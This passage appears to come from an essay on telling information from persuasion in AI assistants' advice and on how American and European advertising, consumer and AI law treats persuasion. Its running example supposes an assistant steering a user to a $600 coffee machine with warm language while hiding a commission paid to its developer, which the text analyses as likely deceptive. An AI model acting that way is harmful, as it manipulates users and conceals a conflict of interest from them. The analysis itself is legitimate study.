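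Sometimes the law changes what messages may contain. Bagwell describes a study of breakfast cereal after American regulators lifted a ban on health claims in 1985, when evidence was growing that fibre might help prevent cancer. People then ate significantly more high-fibre cereal. The advertising also seemed to help people whom other sources of health information had not reached well. Information explains this pattern more easily than image does, because people who already knew about fibre had less to learn. The study combines two tests, one of what the message contained and one of who responded to it.

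A developer could do the same with the coffee machines. One group of users would see the comparison, another the portrait, and a third both. If the third group still bought the $600 machine more often than the first, the reason couldn't be that they didn't know about the cheaper machine. The developer could then ask the third group what they believed about the two machines, to check whether the portrait had misled them about the coffee.

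It would help to use price as a yardstick here, as the lender used interest rates. Suppose 20% of users buy the $600 machine when they see only the comparison, 30% buy it when they also see the portrait, and 30% buy it when they see only the comparison but get $100 off. The portrait then has the same effect on sales as a $100 discount, although users don't gain $100 from it because they still pay full price. The developer can use this figure to judge how strong the portrait is, and a regulator or a user might reasonably be more concerned about a sentence that matches a $100 discount than one that matches a 50-cent discount.

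### Values, one-off choices and tailored messages

Each of these tests becomes harder to run when people ask an assistant about something other than groceries. The difficulty is plainest for the expertise test, because nobody is an expert on how much a person should care about living near their family in the way that pharmacists are experts on aspirin. Experts can still help with the factual parts. A user considering a job in another city may be wrong about rents there, or about how often people who move away visit home, and a developer could check whether the assistant made those beliefs more accurate. But if the user's beliefs were accurate all along and they now care more about adventure, the developer has no expert group to compare them with.

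People who have already moved know what it is like, as pharmacists know what is in the pills. But moving may have changed what they care about, and those who stayed may have come to value staying. Treating movers as experts would therefore implicitly apply the later-tastes standard. Asking only people who moved and came back would favour a different set of tastes.

The experience test needs people who have tried the option and can choose it again, and few people choose a city often enough for that. *Advertising, the matchmaker* (Anand and Shachar, 2011) uses a test that doesn't require repeat choices. It studies television networks' advertisements for their own shows, using data on what Americans watched during one week in November 1995. Suppose men generally like action dramas and dislike romantic ones, and women have the opposite tastes. An advertisement that reveals that a show is a romantic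 drama should make women more likely to watch it and men less likely. So if advertisements inform people, viewers who have seen more of them should choose shows that suit them better.

Anand and Shachar found that advertisements for television shows made some viewers less likely to watch them. In one of their illustrations, seeing a single advertisement reduced a viewer's chance of watching a show that suited them relatively badly from 35.5% to 18.4%. Overall, one advertisement reduced the chance that a viewer would miss their best option by about 10%. The result is striking because the networks gave up advertising time to run advertisements that drove some viewers away.

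An assistant's developer could look for the same thing by having users describe their needs before the conversation, then checking whether information about a machine put off the people it didn't suit. If a description of the $600 machine makes everybody want it more, including people who mostly drink tea, it probably doesn't do much to help them judge whether the machine is right for them. Passing this test wouldn't show that users benefited, because an assistant can put users off many unsuitable products and still leave them no better off, as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example.

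The matching test also relies on knowing what suits people, which Anand and Shachar inferred from the choices of similar viewers. That is reasonable for television, where millions of people choose between the same few shows, but less so for a job in a particular city, where each user faces different options. The test also can't distinguish an assistant that changed the user's tastes from one that misled them, because in both cases the user's choice would fit their earlier description of themselves less well. To tell which had happened, a developer would need to ask what the user believed.

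Tailoring interferes with all four tests. Ackerberg could count how many times a household had seen the yogurt advertisements because the advertisements were the same for everyone. An assistant, however, might give the portrait to users who have mentioned beautiful kitchens and the comparison to users who have mentioned money. If the first group then buys more expensive machines, they might have done so anyway. Anand and Shachar faced a milder version of this problem. People see advertisements for shows during the programmes they already watch, so the model had to include the link between what people watch and which advertisements they see.

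Random assignment is a better solution when the developer controls the assistant. The assistant could write both a comparison and a portrait for every user and show one at random. Each user would read different text, but the users who saw portraits would be similar, on average, to those who saw comparisons. This works well for a single answer. In a longer conversation, each user's next question depends on the previous answer, so someone who has read the portrait may ask for prices and get a comparison too. The developer can then randomize only the instructions for the whole conversation, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, and learns the effect of those instructions, not of a particular kind of message.

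Averages can also hide opposite effects. Suppose an assistant's advice makes half its users 20% more sensitive to price and the other half 20% less sensitive, starting from the same level. The comparison test will show no change, even though the assistant may be informing one group and making the other easier to overcharge. The developer can divide users into groups before the experiment, perhaps by income or by how much they know about coffee, but these groups may not capture differences in how the assistant treats people if it responds to small details in a conversation.

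Even a clear result describes the group, not each person in it. In the coffee bean example, information accounted for seven of the eight extra purchases among every 100 new users who heard about the beans. The developer can't tell which buyers made those seven purchases, and some of the eight extra buyers may have bought a bag because of both information and persuasion.

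## Why did American law stop treating persuasive advertising as a harm?

From the late 1950s to the early 1980s, American regulators and some courts treated persuasive advertising as a harm to competition. They had no experiments like those above and reasoned more simply that if competing products are identical, advertising can't help buyers find the better one. The regulators' campaign stalled when they turned to products that differ. By then the Supreme Court had begun to protect advertising because it informs people.

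### Brown on trade symbols

*Advertising and the public interest* (Brown, 1948), an article about trademarks and brand names, which Brown called trade symbols, made an early legal argument against persuasive advertising. American firms were spending about $3 billion a year on advertising, and Brown asked what the public got for it. Brown considered information useful because most buyers would otherwise have a lot of trouble finding out what was for sale. But Brown thought most advertising aimed to persuade, which made people want more without giving them more to spend. Moving buyers from one product to another also used up resources that could have produced something else.

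Brown therefore wanted courts to protect trade symbols only against uses that would confuse buyers. *Breakfast with Batman*, Litman's tribute to Brown's article, explains why. Shoppers use a familiar name to identify who made a product, and they couldn't do so if anyone could use the name. Protecting the name's persuasive power as well would help its owner avoid competition and charge more, with no benefit to the public. In one of Brown's examples, the sellers of Sun-Kist oranges failed to stop an Illinois baker from selling Sun-Kist bread. Under Brown's principle, it matters whether shoppers would think the orange sellers had made the bread, but not whether the baker gained from an attractive name.

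Trademark owners also wanted protection against "dilution", in which a mark loses some of its persuasive power even though no shopper is confused. Brown's example was a red package, which stands out less if half the boxes on the shelf are red. Congress gave the owners of famous trademarks a federal remedy for dilution in 1995. Litman adds that judges had also stretched the idea of confusion. One ruled against the Pink Panther Patrol, a New York street patrol that protected gay people, because the public might think the film studio had approved the name. *The Modern Lanham Act* reports that many economists and lawyers had by then rejected Brown's supposed "monopoly phobia" and presumed that brands and advertising were useful.

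### Bleach and steel wool

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer-protection law, began its campaign in 1957 by challenging Procter & Gamble's purchase of Clorox. Procter made no bleach, so the merger removed no existing rival, but Procter was the country's largest advertiser and bought advertising at a discount. Broadcasting Telecasting (1963), a trade magazine, reported the FTC's finding that Clorox could now get at least a third more television time for the same money.

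In *Federal Trade Commission v. Procter & Gamble Co* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld the FTC's findings. All liquid bleach was chemically identical, yet Clorox had 48.8% of national sales and cost as much as other brands or more. It spent almost $3.7 million on advertising in 1957, more than nine cents for every dollar of sales. The justices described this advertising as "imprinting the value of its bleach in the mind of the consumer", and accepted that it and other promotions went far to explain Clorox's market share. They thought new firms would be even more reluctant to compete with Clorox once it had Procter's budget.

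Nobody had measured whether the advertisements changed anyone's tastes. The proof was that the products were the same, Clorox's price was no lower, and it spent heavily on advertising. These facts are good evidence that the advertising wasn't telling buyers about a better bleach, but weaker evidence that it changed what they wanted. Many buyers may not have known that all bleach is alike, just as shoppers who pay extra for branded aspirin may not know what is in it.

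The justices also described how Clorox's rival Purex entered Erie, Pennsylvania, with a new bleach. Purex advertised heavily and took a third of the market in five months, while Clorox's share fell from 52% to 35%. Clorox regained market share with lower prices, a cheap ironing-board cover and more television advertising. The justices treated this as evidence that entering a market is hard, but it also shows that advertising can get a newcomer into one.

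The decision also rested on the point that Procter might otherwise have started selling its own bleach, so legal scholars disagree over whether the advertising advantage alone would have been enough to block the merger. Justice Harlan agreed with the result, but he rejected the point about Procter's own bleach and relied on the advertising advantage. Even so, he doubted that anyone could tell where advertising stopped being healthy competition, and he thought consumers should decide which parts of a product, including its advertising, were useful.

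The FTC made a similar case about scouring pads when it ordered General Foods to sell S.O.S., the leading maker of household steel wool (*In the Matter of General Foods Corporation*, 1966). A federal appeals court upheld the order in 1967. *The Obsolescence of Advertising in the Information Age* (Woodcock, 2018) reports that General Foods got bulk discounts on television advertising that S.O.S.'s closest competitor, Brillo, could not get, and that the FTC blamed this advantage for Brillo's sale to Purex. The judges found that steel-wool pads were "functionally identical", that advertising had created the preference for S.O.S., and that the merger had raised "psychological barriers to entry".

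### Lemon juice and cereal

The FTC went further in 1974, when it accused Borden, the owner of ReaLemon, of illegally maintaining a monopoly, this time without a merger at issue. ReaLemon had up to about 90% of the American market for processed lemon juice and sometimes cost over 30% more than other brands. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the FTC's order in *Borden, Inc., Petitioner, v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent* (1982). The judges accepted that ReaLemon was not objectively different in quality from other brands. ReaLemon's own president had written in a marketing plan that "Processed lemon juice is processed lemon juice". The judges attributed the higher price to years of advertising, and agreed that the brand's strength also helped keep competitors out.

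But the judges said that a successful brand built by advertising does not by itself create a presumption of monopoly power. Borden broke the law through its pricing. When Golden Crown, a small Chicago firm, expanded into other cities, Borden cut ReaLemon's price where competition was strongest and raised it elsewhere.

Suppose each firm's juice costs 50 cents a bottle to produce, including 45 cents for inputs that vary with output, such as lemon concentrate and glass. If buyers will pay 30% more for ReaLemon, Borden can charge 52 cents and still make a small profit. Golden Crown must then charge 40 cents for buyers to find its juice equally attractive, so it loses money on every bottle even though it is as efficient as Borden.

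Woodcock reads the decision as a ruling against persuasive advertising itself, since a brand can draw customers from rivals only if its price is low enough. The remedy's history suggests a narrower reading. The administrative law judge who first heard the case for the FTC wanted Borden to license the ReaLemon name to competitors for ten years. That would have weakened the brand directly, but the FTC dropped the idea and restricted only Borden's pricing.

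Judge Cornelia Kennedy dissented. She did not think it was the FTC's job to decide which consumer preferences were "rational" and which "irrational". She argued that a brand name assures buyers of quality, and that it is sensible to pay something for that assurance. The administrative law judge had found that Golden Crown sold an adulterated product, which is a serious problem for the FTC's proof, because juices that are identical when properly made are not the same purchase if one may have been tampered with. This finding doesn't show that the assurance was worth 30%. But Kennedy would have objected even if it was worth less, because she thought a firm could legitimately profit from a preference its advertising had created.

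*Borden, Inc., Petitioner, v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent* (1983), a short Sixth Circuit order, records that the FTC and Borden agreed to settle, with two commissioners dissenting, and that the Supreme Court vacated the 1982 judgment. Woodcock says the opinions from this period remain good law, but acknowledges that this one was vacated. A vacated judgment doesn't bind later courts, so the surviving precedents are the bleach and steel-wool cases, which are both about mergers.

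In its case against Kellogg and other cereal makers, the FTC could no longer say that the products were identical. It mainly argued that the companies had launched so many brands that no gap in the market was large enough for a newcomer. It also alleged that they made "basically similar" cereals and used advertising to emphasize trivial differences such as colour and shape. An administrative law judge rejected the case in 1981, finding that people wanted variety in cereal and that advertising told them what the products were like. To show that the differences were trivial, the FTC would have had to say how much people should care about the shape of their cereal, which is the kind of judgment Kennedy objected to.

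The last case ended in 1984, when the FTC itself cleared Maxwell House of trying to monopolize coffee sales in the eastern United States. Coffees differ in taste and quality, and the commissioners concluded that consumers had "gained valuable information from Maxwell House promotions".

Politics also played a part. Members of Congress had introduced bills to end the cereal case, and both Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan disowned it while running for president. Reagan's administration then dropped the appeal. Beales and Muris (2016), in *FTC Consumer Protection at 100*, call the 1970s a disastrous decade in which the FTC tried to become "the second most powerful legislature in Washington". Woodcock gives more weight to the informative view of advertising, because later administrations of both parties did not revive the campaign. That is plausible, though memories of the backlash might also have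 deterred them.

### Protection for information

When Brown wrote, the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech did not cover commercial advertising. The Supreme Court changed this in 1976 in *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council*, when it struck down a ban on advertising prescription drug prices. The justices reasoned that a free-enterprise economy depends on many private decisions, and that the public has an interest in those decisions being "intelligent and well informed". False advertising remained unprotected.

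In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on electric utilities promoting the use of electricity. The justices wrote that their concern for commercial speech "is based on the informational function of advertising". Under the test the Court adopted, a government may restrict truthful advertising for a lawful product only if the restriction directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary.

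This leaves it unclear how far the First Amendment protects advertising that only persuades. It protects a list of drug prices but not a lie about them, and a picture of Santa Claus drinking Coke is neither information nor a lie. If advertising is protected because it informs people, the case for protecting the picture is weak. Yet the utility in *Central Hudson* wanted to increase demand, and the justices protected its advertisements without making it separate the facts from the encouragement. It is also unclear whether the portrait of the $600 coffee machine's owners would be protected.

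Many economists would not regulate persuasive advertising. Rubin (1997), in *Information Regulation (Incl. Regulation of Advertising)*, concludes that regulators should not restrict truthful information. This position is strong for advertisements of drug prices, but it barely applies to an advertisement whose effect doesn't come from information.

### Has search made advertising obsolete?

Woodcock argues that the FTC should resume its campaign, because people no longer need advertisements to learn about products. By 2003, about 96% of the websites of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, carried product information, up from 64% in 1997. People can find that information through search engines when they want it, and they can learn more about using a product from customer reviews than from an actor in an advertisement. Because firms have kept spending heavily on advertising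 anyway, Woodcock infers that most of it now works by persuasion. He would treat all advertising as illegal monopolization, except for product information on firms' own websites and retailers' product pages.

Woodcock calls advertising "persuasive" both when it changes preferences and when it adds pleasure to a product, and he accepts that the same picture of Santa may do both. He argues that the harm must be greater than the pleasure, because firms have less reason to invent better products if they can win customers with images. The best Super Bowl commercial, he says, is worth far less to people than the invention of television. But that comparison is too simple, because a regulator would need to compare the pleasure a campaign gives with the innovation that the same campaign prevents, and the lost innovation would be very hard to estimate.

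The claim that advertising no longer informs people is also too strong. Tsai and Honka found that advertisements still made people aware of car insurers in the 2010s, even though anyone could look up insurers online.

This matters most for products that people have never heard of and can't search for by name. Woodcock replies that they can search for "the products I probably don't know that I need". When he tried this on Google, the results included a list of Korean beauty products. If people don't run such searches, he says, we should respect their preference not to explore, and they will still hear about new things from friends. But someone who never thinks of searching hasn't chosen not to know, and may benefit from being told, like the unaware customer in the café example. Woodcock's better point is that advertising may displace recommendations from friends. If it does, people would learn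 about different products but not more of them.

Another objection is Nelson's argument that heavy advertising spending signals a good product. Woodcock (2019), in *Advertising as Monopolization in the Information Age*, replies that a firm could donate the money to charity and announce the donation on its website. The donation would show equal confidence in its product, but only to people who looked it up. A donation that nobody hears about also wouldn't bring in the first-time buyers on whom Nelson's argument depends.

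Advertising also pays for newspapers and search engines. Woodcock calls this funding a covert tax, which the public pays through higher prices and worse products without voting on it. He estimates that Americans pay at least $300 billion a year to support services that cost at most $100 billion to run. He would rather fund them through ordinary taxes. His comparison assumes that advertising raises prices, but Benham found that eyeglasses cost more in states that banned advertising them. Public funding would also give governments influence over the newspapers that report on them.

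Woodcock answers Kennedy's question of who decides by saying that competition law is already paternalistic in a limited way, because it tries to make sure that the best products win. He adds that actual purchases don't always reveal what people prefer, and, like Bernheim and Rangel, cites tourists who look the wrong way in British traffic. But those tourists are mistaken about a fact, while someone who enjoys associating Coke with Christmas may not be mistaken about anything. Banning nearly all advertising would spare the FTC from judging each advertisement, but only because the ban itself would assume that persuasion has no value worth keeping.

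Finally, Woodcock argues that advertising without useful information should lose its First Amendment protection, as false advertising does. The analogy is imperfect because a true advertisement that repeats information already online doesn't leave people worse informed, as a false one does. A court could accept everything Woodcock says about search engines and still protect such advertisements.

### When the source of information can persuade

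AI assistants strengthen part of Woodcock's argument. A user can ask one which coffee machines they have overlooked and get a better answer than they would by searching for products they don't know about. If so, an ad below the chat adds even less information.

But Woodcock's proposal depends on keeping the source of information separate from the source of persuasion. He concedes that regulators could not ban a picture of Santa from Coca-Cola's own website, because it might tell visitors something about the experience of drinking Coke, and that information can't be separated from the persuasion. An assistant's answers raise this difficulty all the time. The same paragraph can say how long a machine takes to heat up and make the user want to be the kind of person who owns it. A ban on advertising would not cover that paragraph if nobody had paid for it, and a user who checked it by asking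 the assistant to summarize the reviews would be relying on the same source.

The bleach case suggests a test that avoids some of this. A developer could test an assistant with two bottles of bleach that have the same contents, one priced at $3 and the other at $4. Suppose 15 in 100 users choose the more expensive bottle from a plain list, and 40 in 100 choose it after talking to the assistant. Better information about the bleach can't explain the additional 25. If those users get nothing for the extra dollar, they are worse off by their tastes both before and after the conversation.

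The developer can run this test without knowing anyone's tastes but, to meet Kennedy's objection, would have to make sure that the two bottles were equally reliable and that users had no reason to doubt it. The developer would also need to ask users why they chose the brand, since some might enjoy it and others might have acquired a false belief. The test helps little when the options really differ. The FTC ran into that problem with cereal, and it would be much harder to solve for a user choosing between two cities.

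Whether American governments could act on such results depends partly on whether an assistant's output counts as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company over her son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal trial judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of the case, that a chatbot's output was speech, though she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the case wasn't about advertising, but the users' right is close to the one at issue in *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy*, where consumers had sued to get information about drug prices.

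If courts protect assistants' answers on that basis, a government could probably defend a rule that adds information more easily than one that removes persuasion. For example, it might require a shopping assistant to mention the $250 machine. Banning the portrait of the $600 machine's owners would be harder to justify, because the government would have to show how the portrait harmed users who already knew about the cheaper machine.

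## What do consumer-protection and AI laws ask about influence?

Regulators can already act against some of what an assistant might do to sell a coffee machine, though a rule requiring assistants to mention cheaper machines would be new. American and European consumer laws cover misleading sales talk, and the European Union has also banned certain manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. Under nearly all of these laws, a regulator has to show that something distorted a person's decision, and changing what the person wants doesn't count as a distortion by itself.

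A single case illustrates the differences. A user asks an assistant which coffee machine to buy. The assistant gives the correct prices of two machines, $250 and $600, and explains that they make the same coffee. It then recommends the $600 one in warm, personal language. The user has complained about rushed mornings, and the assistant writes that this machine belongs in the kitchen of someone who has decided to slow down. Nothing in the answer is false, but the assistant doesn't mention that the maker of the $600 machine pays the assistant's developer a commission.

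### Deception

The FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In a policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) listed three elements that every deception case needs:

1. A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
2. It would mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do.

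The FTC doesn't have to show that a practice actually fooled anyone. It considers "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately", so an answer can be deceptive even if every statement in it is true. Leaving out a fact can also be deceptive, but only if something else in the conversation misleads people without it. It isn't enough that the information would have helped consumers.

In the coffee case, the advice is misleading because it appears impartial. Someone who asks an assistant for a recommendation will probably assume that it picked the machine to suit their needs. Under a separate FTC policy on advertising that looks like something else (FTC, 2016), an advertisement can be deceptive about its source even if every claim about the product is true. The case would then depend on whether users would be likely to choose differently if they knew about the commission.

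The second element protects firms from far-fetched interpretations, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. If a firm aims a practice at a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. An assistant may aim each answer at one person, and it is unclear how much of that person's situation the FTC would attribute to the reasonable consumer.

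### Puffery and substantiation

Warm language is mostly safe by itself, because the FTC generally doesn't pursue subjective claims about how something tastes, feels or looks, or puffery, which is exaggeration so obvious that ordinary consumers don't take it seriously. But the FTC rejected the puffery defence of a firm that had called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the phrase made the firm's other exaggerated claims more believable.

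The FTC also leaves opinions alone, but only if they are correctly stated and honestly held, and consumers understand their source and limits. The user in the coffee case doesn't know about the commission, so the assistant's recommendation may lose the protection that the same words would have in an ordinary advertisement. An opinion can also be deceptive if the speaker misrepresents its basis. An assistant would do this if it called the machine its favourite after years of bad coffee, because it has never drunk coffee. It is also hard to say what honestly holding an opinion would mean for an assistant.

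The FTC also expects advertisers and their agencies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they publish it, so a firm can break this rule even if its claim turns out to be true. If an advertisement mentions tests or studies, the FTC expects the firm to have at least that level of evidence. Otherwise, the evidence required depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts consider reasonable.

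In the coffee case, a claim that the machine heats up in under a minute needs support, such as a measurement, but a line about someone who has decided to slow down doesn't, because it makes no testable claim. "Owners report calmer mornings" may sound similar, but it is a factual claim. The requirement therefore gives sellers some reason to prefer a portrait of the buyer to facts about the machine. It is also harder to meet in a conversation than in print. An advertiser can check a slogan once, but an assistant writes new claims for every user, so its developer would have to check the underlying data and how the assistant uses it.

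### Unfairness

A practice that misleads nobody can still be unfair. The FTC described its test for unfairness in a 1980 letter to two senators. The practice must cause substantial injury to consumers, they must not have been able to reasonably avoid it, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. Congress wrote these principles into law in 1994. The FTC later said that, after the backlash of the 1970s, it almost entirely avoided using its unfairness power in the 1990s.

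A small loss can be substantial if it affects many people. Suppose 100,000 users buy the $600 machine because the answer changed their tastes. As in the earlier example, each user is $100 worse off judged by their earlier tastes and $150 better off judged by their later ones. The total is an injury of $10 million by the first standard or a benefit of $15 million by the second, and the FTC's test has no rule for choosing between the two standards.

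The FTC would probably avoid that choice. It wrote that it brings unfairness cases "not to second-guess the wisdom of particular consumer decisions" but to stop sellers from creating or exploiting obstacles to people's own decisions. The secret commission is a plausible obstacle, and users can't easily protect themselves from something they don't know about. The developer might reply that commissions pay for a free assistant, and the FTC would have to weigh that benefit.

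The letter also covers "undue influence" over highly susceptible buyers, such as the promotion of fake cures to cancer patients. But in a footnote, the FTC concedes that undue influence in advertising is hard to define, and says it therefore acts only against practices that resemble coercion and cause significant injury. Emotional harm is ordinarily not enough, so a few sentences about slow mornings would fall far short of this standard.

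### European consumer law

Under the general test in the EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a practice is unfair if the trader fails to show the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect, and the practice materially distorts the average consumer's behaviour or is likely to do so. A practice materially distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a transactional decision they would not otherwise have made. The average consumer is defined as reasonably well informed, observant and careful, but if a trader targets a group, regulators consider the effect on an average member of that group.

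The directive also has a narrower test for misleading omissions, which covers hiding the commercial purpose of a practice if that purpose isn't obvious from the context and hiding it is likely to change a consumer's decision. The coffee recommendation fits that description well. The directive also blacklists some practices, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that they affect decisions. They include paid promotion in editorial content and paid rankings in search results, unless the trader discloses the payment. A regulator could argue that an assistant's list of coffee machines is a set of search results.

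Undue influence has a more precise definition here than in American law. A trader exerts it by exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure, even without force or threats, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. An assistant may have some power over users who trust it and have told it a lot about themselves, but a warm recommendation isn't pressure. The argument for undue influence would be stronger if the user had mentioned a recent bereavement and the assistant kept returning to it to make the sale. Regulators may consider whether a trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair someone's judgement.

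European legislators explicitly left room for persuasion. The directive permits exaggerations not meant to be taken literally. Its preamble also allows product placement and brand differentiation to affect how people see products and what they do, as long as they can still make an informed decision. An economist would put much of this under persuasive influence, or under the complementary view.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

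Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act applies to AI systems in particular, and it isn't limited to buying and selling. It prohibits a system only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques that people are not conscious of, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The objective or the effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
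- The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The second and third conditions closely follow the 2005 directive. The other two make the ban much narrower than consumer law. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) distinguish manipulation from "lawful persuasion". A system breaks the ban only if the distortion it causes goes beyond lawful persuasion, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Lawful persuasion is transparent and respects people's autonomy. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason, as long as people get accurate and relevant information, can find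 out what the system is for, and remain free to judge for themselves.

Lawyers have disagreed about whether intent is required. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) interprets the guidelines as requiring the provider or deployer to intend significant harm, which could mean that manipulating people for their own benefit is legal. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with the Act, which covers systems with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. The Act's preamble also says that intent to cause significant harm is not necessary.

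The coffee recommendation doesn't fit the Commission's description of lawful persuasion, because the assistant hides a reason for making it. It probably still isn't illegal under the AI Act, because even if hiding the commission is a deceptive technique, spending an extra $350 on a working coffee machine is unlikely to be significant harm for most people. The ban is more relevant to a user who is deciding whether to take a job in another city. A deceptive answer could do that user serious financial or psychological harm, and a regulator wouldn't need to show that anyone was selling something.

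### Taking away the payment

Now suppose that nobody pays the developer and the assistant gives exactly the same answer. The user's new enthusiasm for slow mornings and the extra $350 are the same.

| Test | Secret payment | No payment |
|---|---|---|
| FTC: deception | Probably deceptive, if knowing about the payment would affect users' choices | Probably not deceptive |
| FTC: substantiation | Factual claims about the machine need a reasonable basis | May not apply, because nobody is advertising the machine |
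| FTC: unfairness | Possible, but the FTC must show a substantial net injury | Unlikely, because users know about the cheaper machine |
| EU: misleading omission | Probably unfair | Probably not unfair |
| EU: undue influence | Unlikely without pressure | Unlikely without pressure |
| AI Act: manipulation | Possibly a deceptive technique, but probably too little harm | Still applies, but this is probably lawful persuasion |

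The payment matters so much to regulators because it is a fact the user wasn't told. If there were no payment, the user would know everything relevant about the two machines and the source of the advice. None of the laws has a test for whether the user should have come to care more about slow mornings.

Some of the tests can still apply because of the developer's own business. If the developer advertises the assistant as neutral but has designed it to favour expensive products, the FTC could treat that advertising as deceptive. European regulators can also examine users' decisions about the assistant itself. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026) that "transactional decision" is now interpreted to include continuing to use a service. So if an assistant's warmth kept people subscribing by impairing their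 ability to decide, regulators could act even if no seller had paid anyone.

A shop normally has no duty to tell customers about its rivals' products. Under the FTC's policy, leaving out the $250 machine would be a violation only if it made something else misleading, as it might if the assistant claimed to have compared everything on the market. If the assistant only listed the $600 machine's merits in reply to a question about that machine, the user could lose $350 to selective disclosure without a clear violation.

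### Proving what someone would otherwise have chosen

American and European regulators both care whether people would have decided differently. They can observe only the decision a user made, and that decision could be compared with what the user would have done in several different situations.

Suppose a developer randomly assigns 3,000 users to three equal groups and gives each group a different answer, all of which describe both machines accurately. The $600 machine is bought by 120 users who see a plain comparison, 240 who see the warm recommendation with the commission disclosed, and 300 who see it without the disclosure. The warm recommendation adds 120 sales per 1,000 users, and hiding the commission adds another 60.

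Only the 60 users matter in a case about deception or a misleading omission. The other 120 would also have chosen differently without the influence, but they had all the information and decided after reading it. Persuasive influence therefore meets the condition that the person would otherwise have chosen differently, but it falls outside these laws because it need not impair the person's ability to make an informed decision. A regulator who compared the third group only with the first would count 180 sales, three times the number due to the deception.

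As in the coffee bean example, the experiment doesn't show which buyers were affected. A regulator can still fine the developer, but a court that wants to refund only those buyers can't identify them.

Regulators therefore avoid demanding direct proof. The FTC needs only a likely effect, which it equates with likely injury. It presumes that express claims, and implied claims the seller intended to make, are material. It presumes the same of an omission if the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary consumer would need the information. It also usually treats claims about cost, safety and durability as material. In other cases it may rely on surveys, testimony, or evidence that products with the advertised feature cost more than similar products without it.

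Surveys are weak evidence when tastes may have changed. A user who now loves slow mornings might honestly report that the commission would have made no difference, because they are answering with their current tastes. Another might be angry about the commission and claim they would never have bought the machine. A randomized experiment avoids both problems, but the developer usually controls the assistant, the conversations and the data. A regulator repeating the experiment a year later might also find that the developer had replaced the model.

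### Rules in 2025 and 2026

American regulators have so far relied mostly on these older powers. In February 2025, the FTC finalized an order against DoNotPay, a company that had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. In September 2025, the agency ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to young people and how they make money from users' engagement. Neither order created a rule about how an assistant may recommend things.

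Britain's Competition and Markets Authority says existing consumer law applies to AI agents just as it does to people, according to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*. It can impose fines of up to 10% of global turnover. One of its concerns is that agents designed for commercial goals may lead to "worse personal outcomes" for consumers. Regulators would still have to decide whose tastes determine which outcomes are worse.

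The most ambitious proposal is the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November 2026. It would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in all member states, while keeping the substance of the existing tests. It is not yet law. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the Council still have to take positions, and that the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force. A timetable in *Digitalregeln* by Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) has the whole Act binding by 2030 at the latest. The Act would let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases, whereas it now only coordinates national authorities, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026).

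Article 10 of the proposal would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their behaviour. Similar rules already apply to online platforms, but the new ban would cover every trader with an online interface. According to Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, the proposed blacklist contains ten manipulative designs, including presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. An assistant might come close to this if it asked a user who picked the $250 machine whether they really wanted to stay rushed.

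The proposal's rules on buying agents directly address the secret commission. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that users would choose whether to confirm every contract, only some or none. Whatever they chose, if the agent's provider was paid for proposing a contract or had another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation. This requirement would apply without proof that the payment changed the user's decision.

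These rules apply to software that can conclude contracts, including, Dolejš reports, agents whose users approve each purchase. An assistant that only recommends the $600 machine and links to a shop would probably fall outside them, although its influence on the user might be identical. The ordinary rules on misleading omissions would still apply to it. Even an assistant that could buy the machine would have nothing to disclose if nobody had paid and it had no other conflict of interest.

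According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a general ban on personalized advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the proposed article on personalized advertising covers only minors and sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

The proposal would also let people turn off addictive design features that encourage excessive spending. Regulators could enforce this without working out what anyone would otherwise have bought.

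## Do people still want what an AI assistant steered them to?

Rules that make an assistant disclose a payment rely on users choosing differently once they know about it. Rules against distorting decisions require a way to tell whether a user wanted the product anyway. Salvi and colleagues studied both questions in an experiment where people chose a book they expected to receive.

### One book in five

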